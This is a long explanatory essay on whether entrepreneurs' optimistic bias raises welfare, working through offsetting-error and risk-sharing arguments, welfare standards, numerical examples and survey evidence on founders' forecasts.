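# Whether optimistic bias raises welfare: offsetting errors, entrepreneurial risk and the cost of mistaken beliefs

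## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Optimistic bias is the tendency to believe that good outcomes are more likely, or bad outcomes less likely, than they are. People who start businesses are the standard example. About 35 percent of small American firms survive five years, but founders put their own chances at 60 percent on average, according to figures City Journal took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Some writers have argued, on two separate grounds, that an error of that size leaves people better off, although it would be expected to leave them worse off.

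One argument, the offsetting-error claim, is about the founder. In this argument, optimism counteracts other mistakes that hold people back, such as excessive caution, so the optimist's choice is closer to what a person free of both errors would choose. Optimism is then an offsetting bias, an error that pushes a decision in the opposite direction to another error or distortion.

The other claim, about risk-sharing, concerns society. A new firm may be a good bet on average and still be too risky for one person to bear alone. More of these firms would start if founders could spread the risk over many people. Markets give them little chance to do so, but optimism leads some founders to start these firms anyway. This claim doesn't assume that people are too cautious, because the shortage of firms comes from the market's limited means of sharing risk.

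Optimism could pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (Santos-Pinto and Dell'Era, 2015) models founders selling shares in their firms. In this model, optimism makes the founders worse off but can benefit the outside investors.

### Where the claims come from

Adam Smith described the bias in 1776 in *The Wealth of Nations*, under the heading *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*. "The chance of gain is by every man more or less overvalued," Smith wrote, and most people undervalue the chance of loss. Smith's example from working life was the law, where the odds were at least twenty to one against a student ever making a living. In a fair lottery, the one who succeeded would earn what the other twenty had lost. Lawyers' fees fell far short of that, yet young people crowded into the profession, partly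 for the reputation and partly from confidence in their own abilities and luck. Smith also pointed to the neglect of fire insurance, which at least nineteen houses in twenty went without although premiums were moderate, and to the success of lotteries. Lotteries are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Smith added, even sober buyers know a ticket costs more than the chance is worth, and a person who knows that holds no false belief about the odds.

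Smith called all this "absurd presumption" and did not present it as beneficial. Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers (2004) took the same view of founders in *Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy* and asked whether governments that encourage lending to founders are enticing people into ventures that will ruin them.

The view that optimistic bias can be useful also has a long history. The Overcoming Bias post *Overconfident Investing* quotes John Maynard Keynes's warning that enterprise "will fade and die" if people rely on mathematical expectation alone. The post then makes an unusual version of the offsetting-error claim, using "overconfidence" for what is largely optimistic bias. It argues that a strictly rational investor leaves out whatever cannot be quantified, and so misses much of a venture's value, which lies in the knowledge, reputation and contacts it brings.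 Inflated hopes make up for the omission. One acquaintance of the blogger built a product around a strategy for beating the market. The strategy failed, but the software became a popular tool for managing risk. Another also failed to beat the market but ended up with a successful database of earnings forecasts. Both stories are about failures that happened to leave something saleable behind, so they cannot show how often that happens.

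The best-known phrase for the kinder view is Kahneman's, from a 2017 interview, On Being's *Why We Contradict Ourselves and Confound Each Other*: "Overconfident optimism is the engine of capitalism." People open restaurants in New York because they expect to succeed, and at least two-thirds of them give up within a few years. Kahneman had once said he would banish overconfidence if he had a magic wand, but in the interview he was no longer sure. In a condensed excerpt from his 2011 book, he called optimistic bias "both a blessing and a risk" and said that confidence helps by keeping up a founder's mood, raising employees' morale and winning resources from others. Winning resources benefits the founder but may hurt whoever supplied them. The engine metaphor is about how much activity optimism creates, and more activity raises welfare only if the extra firms are worth the resources they use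 up.

The risk-sharing claim appears in a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post concerned a survey in which 383 people imagined decisions about an investment, an award application, an operation or a dinner party. Of those asked what kind of prediction would be best, 32.3 percent chose a moderately optimistic one and 17.7 percent an accurate one. People's approval of a bias is poor evidence that it benefits them, and the comments turned to whether it does. According to others in the thread, a commenter called knzn had argued that entrepreneurs take too little risk because the market does not offer them full diversification, and that optimism might compensate. One commenter who relayed this argument admitted to not following it, and guessed that the market lacked a kind of insurance against failure.

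knzn had also argued that risk-taking benefits other people even where it does not pay the optimist. Economists call such an effect a spillover: a gain or loss to people who did not take the decision and are not paid or charged for it. A commenter illustrated the point with music, where the public may gain more from one popular artist than it loses from ten thousand who tried and failed. Another objected that the ten thousand do cost society something, in unemployment benefits, in medical care and in the more modest work they might have done well. The reply was that a failed artist can still succeed at something else later. Nobody in the exchange put a number on any of this. One further objection applies to most talk of optimism and success: famous winners credit their optimism, but the most spectacular failures may have been just as optimistic.

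### One gamble and four founders

*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) explains that psychologists who study judgment use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from the standards of probability and expected utility. Optimistic bias, which is overestimating how likely a good outcome is, is easy to confuse with overconfidence, which in the strict sense is believing that one's information is more precise than it is. Organizations and Markets (2010), a blog on the economics of firms, makes this distinction when discussing work by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, who found that corporate executives' forecast ranges were too narrow. An executive whose range is too narrow can still be right about the average.

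Risk aversion is a taste and involves no mistake. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person values as much as a given gamble, measures how strong the taste is.

Suppose someone earning a safe $70,000 could start a firm that will bring in either $160,000 or $10,000, with even odds. The average is $85,000. Textbooks often represent risk aversion by valuing each outcome at the square root of the money, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The two outcomes score 400 and 100, for an average of 250. Squaring 250 gives the certainty equivalent, $62,500, which is the safe income this person would value as much as the gamble. Because that is less than $70,000, a realist, whose beliefs match the true probabilities, keeps the job. Any one of three changes would reverse this decision.

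| Founder | What the founder believes | Certainty equivalent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse realist | Even odds of $160,000 or $10,000 | $62,500 | Keeps the job |
| Optimistic bias | 60 percent chance of $160,000, otherwise $10,000 | $78,400 | Starts the firm |
| Overconfidence | Even odds of $130,000 or $40,000 | About $78,600 | Starts the firm |
| Realist with no risk aversion | Even odds of $160,000 or $10,000 | $85,000 | Starts the firm |

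An onlooker who sees three people open firms cannot tell which explanation fits each one. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* lists similar popular explanations, including a love of risk, overconfidence and the pleasure of running one's own business. The explanation matters for welfare. The founder with no risk aversion has chosen well, but the optimist has swapped $70,000 for a gamble that is really worth $62,500 by the optimist's own tastes, and is $7,500 worse off. This judgment uses the true-probability standard of welfare, which applies a person's own preferences to the correct probabilities.

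The same firm can show how one error might offset another. If the salary were $60,000, the realist ought to start the firm, since $62,500 is more. But many people weigh losses much more heavily than gains. They want to win more than $200 before they will risk $100 on a coin toss, according to *Is Being an Optimist Always a Good Thing?*, a Spacesworks company blog post that sets this loss aversion against founders' optimism. Measured from the salary, the firm offers a gain of $100,000 or a loss of $50,000. Someone who counts each dollar lost two and a half times feels that loss as $125,000 and refuses at even odds. If the same person is convinced that the chance of success is 60 percent, the expected gain is $60,000 and the expected felt loss is $50,000, so they start the firm, as the realist would.

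Whether optimism corrects the decision depends on how strong it is. With the salary back at $70,000, this person still correctly refuses if they believe the odds are 60 percent, but if they believe the odds are 70 percent, they start the business and end up worse off. The correction also depends on treating loss aversion as a mistake. If loss aversion simply reflects what the person cares about, optimism has no error to correct.

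Hahn and Harris note that people often show opposing biases at once. In experiments in the 1960s, participants drew coloured chips from a bag and guessed its contents. They changed their minds less than the evidence warranted, yet when they had to pay for evidence, they generally bought too little before deciding. Whether such errors cancel out depends on their sizes and on whether they affect the same decision.

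### Sharing the risk

Diversification means holding small shares of many separate risks, so that gains and losses largely cancel. Smith observed that a merchant with twenty or thirty ships at sea could reasonably go without insurance, because the ships "insure one another."

Suppose a hundred people each start the firm described above, and each holds one percent of every firm. Their average income is still $85,000. The standard deviation, the typical swing around that average, is $75,000 for someone who owns one whole firm, but $7,500 for someone who owns a share of a hundred independent firms. (A recession that hit every firm together would not cancel out in this way.) The certainty equivalent rises from $62,500 to about $84,800, so all hundred realists would give up their $70,000 jobs. The difference, about $22,000, is the cost of undiversified risk, the risk specific to one venture that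 its owner has not shared with others. Knzn's argument depends on this loss, though how much of the risk real founders bear has to be measured.

Optimism gets the firm started but does not close the gap, because the founder still bears all the risk. Average output rises by $15,000 a firm, while each founder ends up $7,500 worse off. If the founder also receives everything the firm earns, nobody else gains. The risk-sharing claim therefore needs something more, such as benefits to customers, workers or investors.

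Smith also noticed that diversification doesn't help with bets that lose money on average. The more lottery tickets a person buys, the more certain the loss. So if a venture loses money on average, the lack of a market for sharing its risk is no ground for complaint. Optimism may also be partly responsible for founders' lack of diversification. Cervellati, Pattitoni and Savioli, in work on Italian entrepreneurs, argue that cognitive biases lead founders to put too much of their wealth into their own companies. If they are right, optimism helps cause the lack of diversification it is supposed to offset.

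### Second best

Both claims share a pattern from the general theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When nobody can remove one distortion, removing another may make things worse. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates this with a cook who has forgotten the chocolate for a chocolate cake. The cook should bake something else or buy a cake rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

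Lancaster's example had a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a regulated monopoly. The usual rule is to set a regulated price equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. Lancaster showed that, with the other monopoly in place, the regulator should generally set a higher price.

Suppose, for example, that a private bridge costs $1 per crossing to run and charges $4, and nobody can force the toll down. A public ferry beside it costs $2 per crossing to run. Travellers must cross and will take whichever is cheaper. If the ferry charges its true cost of $2, everyone takes it, and each trip uses $2 of resources where the bridge would have used $1. If the ferry charges $5, everyone takes the bridge. Pricing the ferry above its cost therefore saves $1 of resources per trip, as long as the bridge toll stays at $4.

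In the argument about founders, optimism corresponds to the ferry's excessive price, and excessive caution or missing risk-sharing corresponds to the toll. The reasoning doesn't depend on prices, and the economist Gregory Besharov has applied it to psychological biases. But it doesn't justify distortions in general. A ferry price of $3 would have wasted as much as the price of $2, because travellers would still have avoided the bridge. If the toll could come down to $1, there would be no reason to overcharge for the ferry. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, takes the theory's lesson to be that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context, which for optimism is mostly a matter of fact.

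### The questions in order

Anyone judging whether optimism raises welfare has to answer these questions, and the answer to the first fixes what the later ones are measuring.

1. Whose welfare counts, and with which probabilities should it be measured?
2. Do founders really overrate their chances, or do they like risk, or like being their own boss?
3. Which other error does optimism offset, and are the two of similar size in the same decision?
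4. How much undiversified risk do founders carry, and how many worthwhile firms does it prevent?
5. Does optimism start those firms, or mainly ones that would be bad bets even with the risk shared?
6. How much do other people gain from the extra firms?
7. What does the mistake cost founders, and those who lend to them, work for them or depend on them?
8. Could insurance, taxes, contracts or better forecasts bring the same gains for less?

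## Choosing a standard of welfare

In the earlier example, the optimist's decision to leave a $70,000 job was equivalent to losing $7,500 at the true odds, but to gaining $8,400 at the odds the optimist believed. The two calculations differ only in their probabilities, so anyone judging whether optimism made this person better off has to choose which probabilities to use.

### Own beliefs, true probabilities or neither

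Economists usually call an exchange an improvement if everyone involved prefers it, given what they believe. This test can't show whether optimism raises welfare, because people choose what looks best to them. Every voluntary choice is therefore a gain by their own beliefs, however mistaken those are.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a $100 bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought the chance was 90 percent, and Bob thought it was 10 percent. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they agreed that the winner would replace it for $50. Each man expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

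Researchers who study mistaken beliefs usually judge welfare using the true probabilities, but an onlooker may know no more about the pillow than Joe and Bob did. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore propose a belief-neutral criterion. The analyst takes Joe's belief, Bob's belief and every weighted average of the two, and applies each in turn to both men. If the bet does harm under all of them, the analyst can call it harmful without knowing who was right. The pillow bet does harm under every one of these beliefs because the $100 only moves from one man to the other, while the pillow costs $50 whoever wins.

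The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same firm. Suppose the optimistic founder has a sceptical friend who thinks the firm has an even chance of success. The firm is a good choice only if that chance is above about 55 percent, so it is good under the founder's belief but bad under the friend's. The belief-neutral criterion therefore gives no answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues say they did not design it to judge one person's mistake in isolation.

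Suppose that two people with $70,000 salaries each leave their jobs to open a gym in a town that can support only one. Both know that one gym will bring in $160,000 and the other $10,000, but each founder believes they have a 60 percent chance of winning. On the square-root scale used earlier, the two salaries score about 529 in total. The two gyms score 400 and 100, or 500 in total, whichever founder wins. If both founders' welfare counts equally, opening the gyms is therefore a mistake under any belief about who will win.

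| Standard | One founder and a sceptical friend | Two founders in a town with room for one |
|---|---|---|
| Own beliefs | Founder gains $8,400 | Each founder gains $8,400 |
| True probabilities (even odds) | Founder loses $7,500 | Each founder loses $7,500 |
| Belief-neutral | No verdict | Worse than keeping the jobs |

The gym case works because the founders agree about the total and disagree only about who will be lucky. Brunnermeier and colleagues analyse seat belts in the same way. They cite survey evidence that fewer than 15 percent of American motorists would wear one voluntarily. In their model, drivers know the average accident rate, but each is sure that the accidents will happen to other people. Suppose one driver in a hundred has a crash that does $10,000 of harm, and a belt would prevent the harm but is a nuisance equivalent to losing $50. If everyone wore a belt, it would cost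 $50 per driver and save an average of $100, and this follows from the accident rate that the drivers themselves believe.

The belief-neutral criterion can miss a mistake that everyone shares if the true probability lies outside the range of beliefs people hold. A new industry in which founders, lenders and employees are all overoptimistic could therefore pass the test. The analyst also needs evidence that beliefs are distorted, since Joe and Bob might have made their bet for fun. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the related problem of which belief a planner should choose when people's beliefs conflict and may all be wrong, and it credits the belief-neutral criterion with opening the subject.

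A bias can also raise welfare under a belief-neutral standard. In another of Brunnermeier and colleagues' models, one trader can pay for information that helps two traders share their risks. When their beliefs agree, the information is worth twice as much to the pair as to the buyer, so the buyer sometimes declines it even when the pair would gain from the purchase. Mistaken beliefs make the buyer more willing to pay, because each trader expects to profit from betting against the other. But the traders also use the information to make larger bets, so its value to the pair falls as their disagreement grows. The bias helps only if it is strong enough that the buyer purchases the information and weak enough that the betting does not cancel the benefit.

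### Counting hope as part of welfare

So far, all three standards have been applied only to what people end up with. This leaves out the pleasure a founder takes in looking forward to success for months or years. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) built a theory that includes this pleasure in welfare.

In the theory, people enjoy expecting good things, so a person who overrates the future is happier today. They also act on what they believe. Nobody can enjoy the conviction that they will be rich tomorrow while saving as though they will not be, so optimism leads to worse choices and, on average, worse outcomes. The best belief is the one that gives the highest average happiness over a lifetime. With one period of waiting and one period of results, the quantity to maximize is

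well-being = ½ × (expected utility at the believed odds) + ½ × (expected utility at the true odds).

The first half of this welfare measure is what the person hopes for, and the second half is what happens. Optimism raises the first half directly. It lowers the second half only by changing the person's choice, and a small change from the best choice does little harm, much as a small step from the top of a hill loses almost no height. Economists call the gain first-order, meaning it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss second-order, meaning it grows with the square of the bias. The gain is therefore larger when the bias is small enough.

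To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose someone with $10,000 can stake any part of it at even money on an event whose true probability is 60 percent. This person values every doubling of wealth equally, which makes them somewhat more risk-averse than the founder in the earlier example. Their best stake is 20 percent of their wealth if they believe the probability is 60 percent, 30 percent if they believe it is 65 percent, and so on. The last two columns show how much having the bet changes their certainty equivalent, calculated first with the believed probability and then with the true one.

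| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Value of the bet at the believed odds | Value at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (realist) | $2,000 | $203 | $203 |
| 61 percent | $2,200 | $247 | $201 |
| 65 percent | $3,000 | $468 | $149 |
| 70 percent | $4,000 | $858 | −$24 |
| 82 percent | $6,400 | $2,483 | −$1,058 |

One percentage point of optimism adds hope worth $44 and costs $2. At ten points, the cost is about a hundred times as large, and the bet is slightly worse than not betting.

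The theory differs from the offsetting-error claim, though the two are sometimes easy to confuse. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that in their main model, optimism benefits people only by giving them hope. Any change in behaviour that optimism causes makes them worse off, because realists already choose well. Their optimists invest too aggressively, spend too much early in life and sometimes turn down fair insurance. They are also drawn to gambles with a small chance of a very large payoff, even ones that lose money on average, because such gambles give them the most to hope for.

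Several of the assumptions are hard to apply to founders, including the assumption that the choice can be adjusted by small amounts. A bettor can stake an extra $200, but a person usually either leaves a job or stays. With the $70,000 salary, a founder whose belief is anywhere from 50 percent to just under 55 percent stays in the job. Beyond that point the founder quits and loses $7,500, so the loss does not grow gradually with optimism.

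The argument also assumes that the person's choices would otherwise be optimal. If someone already takes too much risk, each bit of added optimism causes a first-order loss, while someone who takes too little risk gains from the change in behaviour as well as from the hope. Whether a small bias does little harm therefore depends on the person's other errors, which is what the offsetting-error claim is about.

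Even where the argument holds, it proves only that the best bias is above zero. In the betting example, a belief of about 82 percent maximizes well-being. At that level the bet itself has negative value, but the pleasure of hoping makes up for it. This result depends on giving a period of hope the same weight as a period of results. Brunnermeier and Parker used other weights in an earlier version of their paper, and the mathematics doesn't determine which are right. A founder who hopes for five years and struggles for one might call for different weights than a founder who hopes for a month and spends a decade repaying debts.

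The model also omits disappointment, treating a poor result as equally painful whether or not the person expected it. If falling short of expectations is itself painful, optimism causes a welfare loss that the formula leaves out, and this loss can grow in proportion to the bias. The model assumes that people are unaware of their bias, so it does not cover a founder who begins to suspect their own optimism.

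Brunnermeier and Parker anticipated the objection that realists would eventually drive optimists out of existence. They replied that their optimists become more realistic as mistakes do more harm, which makes them hard to exploit, and that some environments reward people who take more risk. The first part of this reply makes the theory an awkward fit for founders. Starting a firm is one of the most expensive decisions most people ever make, so under the theory we should expect founders to be fairly realistic about it unless the hope is exceptionally pleasant.

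### Whether optimists are happier

If hope is worth as much as the theory allows, we might expect optimists to lead happier lives. Taylor and Brown (1988) argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. They reviewed research in which happy people showed more of these positive illusions than distressed people did, and people with high expectations of success worked longer and harder.

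Taylor and Brown acknowledged that the evidence linking illusions to mood was largely correlational. In one exception, researchers led some participants in an experiment to credit themselves for success and blame the task for failure. These participants reported better moods than people led to do the reverse. But the experiment concerned how people explain past events, not whether they overrate the future, and a better mood in a laboratory is weak evidence of how well someone's life goes over years.

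The evidence on optimism had a different weakness, which was that it didn't identify who was mistaken. Most people rate their own prospects as better than those of their peers, which cannot be right for everyone, so the group is too hopeful overall. But some of these people do have better prospects, and they may also be the happier ones.

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, challenged the logic and evidence of Taylor and Brown's first article. They argued that students at elite universities may be justified in thinking themselves better than most people. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, answered that students also rate themselves above others at their own university. Colvin and Block also questioned whether depressed people see themselves more accurately, as the first article had suggested. Taylor and Brown agreed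 that the evidence on this was mixed, but said that their case rested on healthy people, who were clearly biased. They added a study of men with HIV, in which those who were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS also looked after their health better. Block and Colvin ended the exchange with a one-page rejoinder, saying that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and that readers should judge for themselves.

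Later work has not fully settled the matter, partly because researchers measure different things. Taylor et al. (2003) used several measures of self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself too favourably, and several judges of mental health. They found that self-enhancement was associated with better mental health. But *Self-enhancement and physical health*, a review that pools earlier studies, lists different ways of identifying a self-enhancer. Some researchers ask people to compare themselves with an average peer, some check self-ratings against test scores or the opinions of others, and some use questionnaires about narcissism. A person can also overrate their charm and still forecast their income accurately.

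De Meza and Dawson (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, came closer to measuring optimistic bias itself by comparing each person's forecasts with what later happened to them. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which asked people every year whether they expected to be financially better off, about the same or worse off in a year's time. A year later, it asked the same people how their finances had changed. De Meza and Dawson scored each answer as 1, 0 or −1 and averaged the scores over 18 annual waves from 1991 to 2009. They classed people as optimists if their average expectation was higher than their average result. Their sample was the 1,601 people who took part in every wave and answered all the necessary questions.

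The study measured well-being with a 12-question test of psychological distress and a question about life satisfaction. It fitted a curve that could rise and fall, so it allowed for the possibility that a little optimism is good for people and a lot is bad. It also controlled for how people's finances had actually turned out, and for income, education, health-related habits such as smoking, and other circumstances.

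| Compared with realists | Psychological distress | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | 11.8 percent higher | 13.5 percent lower |
| Most pessimistic | 37.2 percent higher | 21.8 percent lower |

Extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both did worse than realists, and the pessimists did worst. Among people whose finances neither improved nor worsened on average, distress was lowest at an average expectation of 0.25 and life satisfaction was highest at 0.11, both above the realistic value of zero. Someone would score 0.25 by expecting an improvement one year in four and no change in the other three. The margin of error excluded zero in both cases, though in an alternative version of the analysis it included zero for life satisfaction. Mild optimists may therefore be no worse off than realists, but the results don't support the idea that more optimism is always better.

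It is harder to say whether mistaken expectations cause unhappiness. De Meza and Dawson could not randomly assign levels of optimism over the 18 years, and because they regard optimism as a fairly stable trait, they compared different people rather than tracking changes within each person. They considered whether well-being might affect expectations instead. If happiness simply made people hopeful, the happiest people should have been the most optimistic, but they were not. If a calm life made forecasting easier, people's accuracy should have improved when their well-being did, but the data did not show this. The pattern also remained when they controlled for personality.

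A third factor could still cause both bad forecasts and low well-being. Cognitive ability is one candidate, since de Meza and Dawson did not account for it, and *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* examines its relation to the same kind of forecasting error. The original survey covered roughly 12,000 people, and those who answered for 18 years running may be unusually settled, which could also affect the results. The three-point scale records only the direction of a change, so someone who expected to become rich and received a small raise would count as having forecast correctly.

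The most serious difficulty is that optimism may partly fulfil itself. De Meza and Dawson compared people with similar financial results, so if optimism had helped some of them achieve those results, the comparison would leave out that benefit and count only the disappointment. They acknowledged that they could then firmly conclude only that pessimism is worse than realism, but they also cited experiments in which raising people's optimism had no significant effect on their performance.

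The study cannot separate the effects of disappointment from those of bad decisions. De Meza and Dawson cite research in which the most confident basketball players enjoyed their successful shots less and suffered more from their misses, which is consistent with the disappointment that *Optimal Expectations* leaves out. The survey also covers household finances in the general population, so it offers no direct evidence about founders, whose earnings are discussed later with the costs of optimism. Still, given its findings, anyone who counts a large gain in happiness among the benefits of optimism needs to provide evidence for it.

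### Output, welfare and who gains

People who argue that optimism is good for society often reason that more activity raises output and that higher output raises welfare. The second step can fail because total income doesn't reflect the risk each person bore to produce it. The two gyms add $30,000 to output, yet both founders are worse off. Total income also leaves out effort. A founder who works seventy hours a week for slightly more than they used to earn in a forty-hour job adds to output but may well be worse off.

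The distribution of gains is a separate question. Suppose competition between the gyms lowers prices and leaves their customers $20,000 better off, while the founders lose the equivalent of $15,000 between them. If a dollar counts the same for everyone, there is a net gain of $5,000, so optimism is good for society even though it is bad for the founders. The customers could compensate the founders and still gain, but nobody will ask them to, and some people will object to a benefit that depends on other people's mistakes.

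Some apparent gains are only transfers. Brunnermeier and colleagues observe that when optimistic investors pay too much for shares, the overpayment itself moves money from buyers to sellers without changing the total. Society loses when the high price leads the firm to invest too much. A measure of social welfare that counts a seller's profit from a buyer's optimism should therefore also count the buyer's loss.

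### Why true probabilities are the default

The following sections use the true-probability standard unless otherwise stated. A founder's own beliefs can't serve as the standard because every firm the founder chose to start would count as a good decision under them. The belief-neutral criterion is useful when nobody knows the odds, but it often can't settle whether one founder's decision was good. Brunnermeier and colleagues also start from the premise that welfare should be measured with the objective probabilities, and they offer their criterion for cases where those probabilities are unknown.

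Researchers can often estimate the odds for new firms by observing how many survive and what their owners earn, and can compare these results with what the owners expected. Such records give the average odds for a group, so they support much firmer judgments about founders as a group than about any one founder, who may have an unusually good idea and be right to expect more than the average.

By this standard, a founder who understands the odds and accepts a lower income for independence has made no mistake. Anyone who wants to count the pleasure of hope should list it separately, alongside disappointment, because raising the probabilities to reflect it would make a bad bet look good.

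## Checking that entrepreneurs are optimistic

To apply the true-probability standard, an analyst needs to compare founders' own forecasts with how their firms turned out. A high failure rate alone does not show that founders were mistaken, because they may have known the odds and gone ahead anyway.

### How researchers measure the bias

The most direct way to check is to compare founders' forecasts with later outcomes. One forecast proves little, since a founder who gave their firm an 80 percent chance of success and then went bankrupt may have judged the odds correctly but been unlucky. Among a thousand founders who all said 80 percent, most of the luck averages out, and if only 500 succeed, the group was too hopeful. A recession could make many of them fail at once, so it helps to have data from several years.

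A crude answer scale, such as the 1, 0 or −1 used for the British Household Panel Survey, can make unbiased people look biased. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship* (2014), describe people who have a 40 percent chance of being better off and a 30 percent chance of each of the other two results. "Better" is the most likely result, so they all sensibly forecast it and score 1, but their actual results average only 0.1. They look extremely optimistic, and people whose most likely result is "worse" look extremely pessimistic for the same reason. A comparison of two groups therefore has to allow for any difference in their real prospects.

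Researchers can also ask founders to compare themselves with their peers. This method doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but as in the research on happiness, it can't show which individuals are wrong. It also misses any error that the whole industry shares.

In incentivised tasks, researchers pay participants for accurate estimates, for example of their own score on a test. The payment discourages boasting, and the researchers can compare each estimate with the actual score. But someone who overestimates their test score may still judge the prospects of their new café accurately. Questionnaires about dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good things, are even less directly related to the decision to start a firm, and a person who agrees that things usually go their way may be right.

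### What founders say about their chances

The best-known figures come from Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*. They surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about 64 percent by starting a firm and 30 percent by buying one. The owners put their own odds of success at 8.1 in 10 on average, and a third of them said 10 in 10. They put the odds for "any business like yours" at 5.9 in 10 on average. City Journal gave 60 percent as founders' view of their own chances, but that is close to what these owners said about similar businesses, so founders may be more hopeful about their own firms than City Journal reported.

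Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of firms closed or changed hands within five years, which makes 8.1 in 10 look far too high. The comparison is loose, though, because the survey did not define success, and an owner who sells at a profit after three years has succeeded but is counted as a discontinued business. The typical owner had also been in business for a year, so the survey missed the firms that failed fastest. If 20 firms in every 100 close in their first year and 50 close within five, an owner who has survived the first year has a 50 in 80 chance of lasting all five, or about 63 percent, which is still well below 81. Some answers may not have been serious estimates, since 280 owners gave 10 in 10 both to their own firm and to any firm like it.

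Cooper and colleagues checked whether the owners' odds reflected their preparation, though they did not compare these forecasts with outcomes. They used nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together, these explained about 1 percent of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues considered one possible explanation, that people see an option more favorably once they have chosen it, as researchers have observed among racetrack bettors. If so, some of the optimism came after the decision and could not have caused it.

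Gavin Cassar (2010) studied people who were trying to set up a business. On average, they gave their venture an 81 percent chance of starting to operate, and 48 percent of the ventures did, though some of the others may only have been slow. Kappes and Sharot (2015), in *Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, cite these figures but describe the 81 percent as a share of founders, when it is the average chance that founders stated. They also report that 62 percent overestimated their first-year sales. This suggests milder optimism, because about half would do so if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low. Cassar also found that founders who had planned formally made the least realistic forecasts, perhaps because they focused on the steps in their plan rather than on competitors and outside shocks.

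### Optimism before and after entry

*And a vision appeared unto them of a great profit* (de Meza, Arabshabani and colleagues, 2000) found that self-employed people in Britain expected better financial results than employees did but experienced worse ones. In data from 1990 to 1996, the self-employed were 4.6 times as likely to forecast an improvement and experience a decline as to forecast a decline and experience an improvement. Employees were too hopeful as well, with a ratio of 2.9.

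That comparison doesn't show whether optimists start firms or running a firm makes people optimistic. To separate the two possibilities, Dawson and colleagues used 18 years of answers from the British Household Panel Survey. Their sample included 780 employees who later became self-employed and 7,697 who never did during the survey. They predicted each person's financial results from their employment status, past results and age, then compared the forecasts that people with similar predicted results made for themselves. The last column below shows how much more likely each group was to forecast an improvement than people who were never self-employed.

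| Group | Average forecast | Average result | Extra chance of forecasting an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, never self-employed | 0.24 | 0.10 | – |
| Employees who later became self-employed | 0.32 | 0.10 | 3.6 points |
| Employees in their last year before entry | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5.9 points |
| Established self-employed | 0.35 | 0.09 | 11.2 points |
| Self-employed in their last year before leaving | 0.36 | 0.20 | 7.5 points |
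| Employees who used to be self-employed | 0.28 | 0.11 | 4.6 points |

People who later became self-employed were more optimistic than other employees while they still had a job. This gap was about a third as large as the one for the established self-employed. It is less certain that optimism rises after people become self-employed, because Dawson and colleagues found weaker evidence for this when they tried alternative methods. Realists may also give up self-employment sooner, which would leave a more optimistic group behind even if nobody's outlook had changed. And the self-employed include people such as accountants with their own small practices, so these results may not apply to people who start larger firms.

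Employees' optimism matters for welfare because people choose between a job and a firm, and they may overrate both. In the earlier example, the optimist valued the firm at $78,400 when it was worth $62,500, and left a $70,000 job. If they had also wrongly expected a raise to $80,000, they would have stayed, as a realist would. Optimism distorts the choice only to the extent that people are more optimistic about the firm than about the job. Dawson and colleagues think this is likely, since a new business leaves more room for wishful thinking than a familiar salary does. But they warn that comparing founders with employees exaggerates optimism's effect on entry into entrepreneurship, because many founders would have been optimists in any occupation.

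Managers are optimistic too. *Are entrepreneurs more optimistic and overconfident than managers* (Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag, 2015) compared 2,058 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. Entrepreneurs had the highest dispositional optimism on average, but they were no more optimistic than successful managers. The study also used incentivised tests to measure overestimation, which it calls overconfidence and which is closer to optimistic bias. *Are entrepreneurs more optimistic than managers*, another version of the research, describes these as estimates of one's own ability and of a future stock market price. Entrepreneurs and managers were equally prone to overestimate, and employees were less so.

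*Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers* (Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof, 2025) reports a similar comparison of 2,404 people, which found no difference between entrepreneurs and managers even in dispositional optimism. Both groups overestimated their own abilities more than employees did, but the three groups differed much less in their views of the general economy. Managers don't usually bear the full risk of their decisions, so bearing that risk is unlikely to be what makes people optimistic. Optimism alone also can't explain who starts a firm, since many equally optimistic people work as managers instead.

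### Explanations that require no bias

Founders may have private information that general statistics miss, such as a customer's promise to buy, but this does not seem to explain their high hopes. If it did, the more hopeful founders would do better, and founders as a group would be right on average. The ventures in Cassar's study fell far short of the average forecast, and in *Curb your enthusiasm*, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019) found that self-employed people with above-average optimism earned about 30 percent less than the others.

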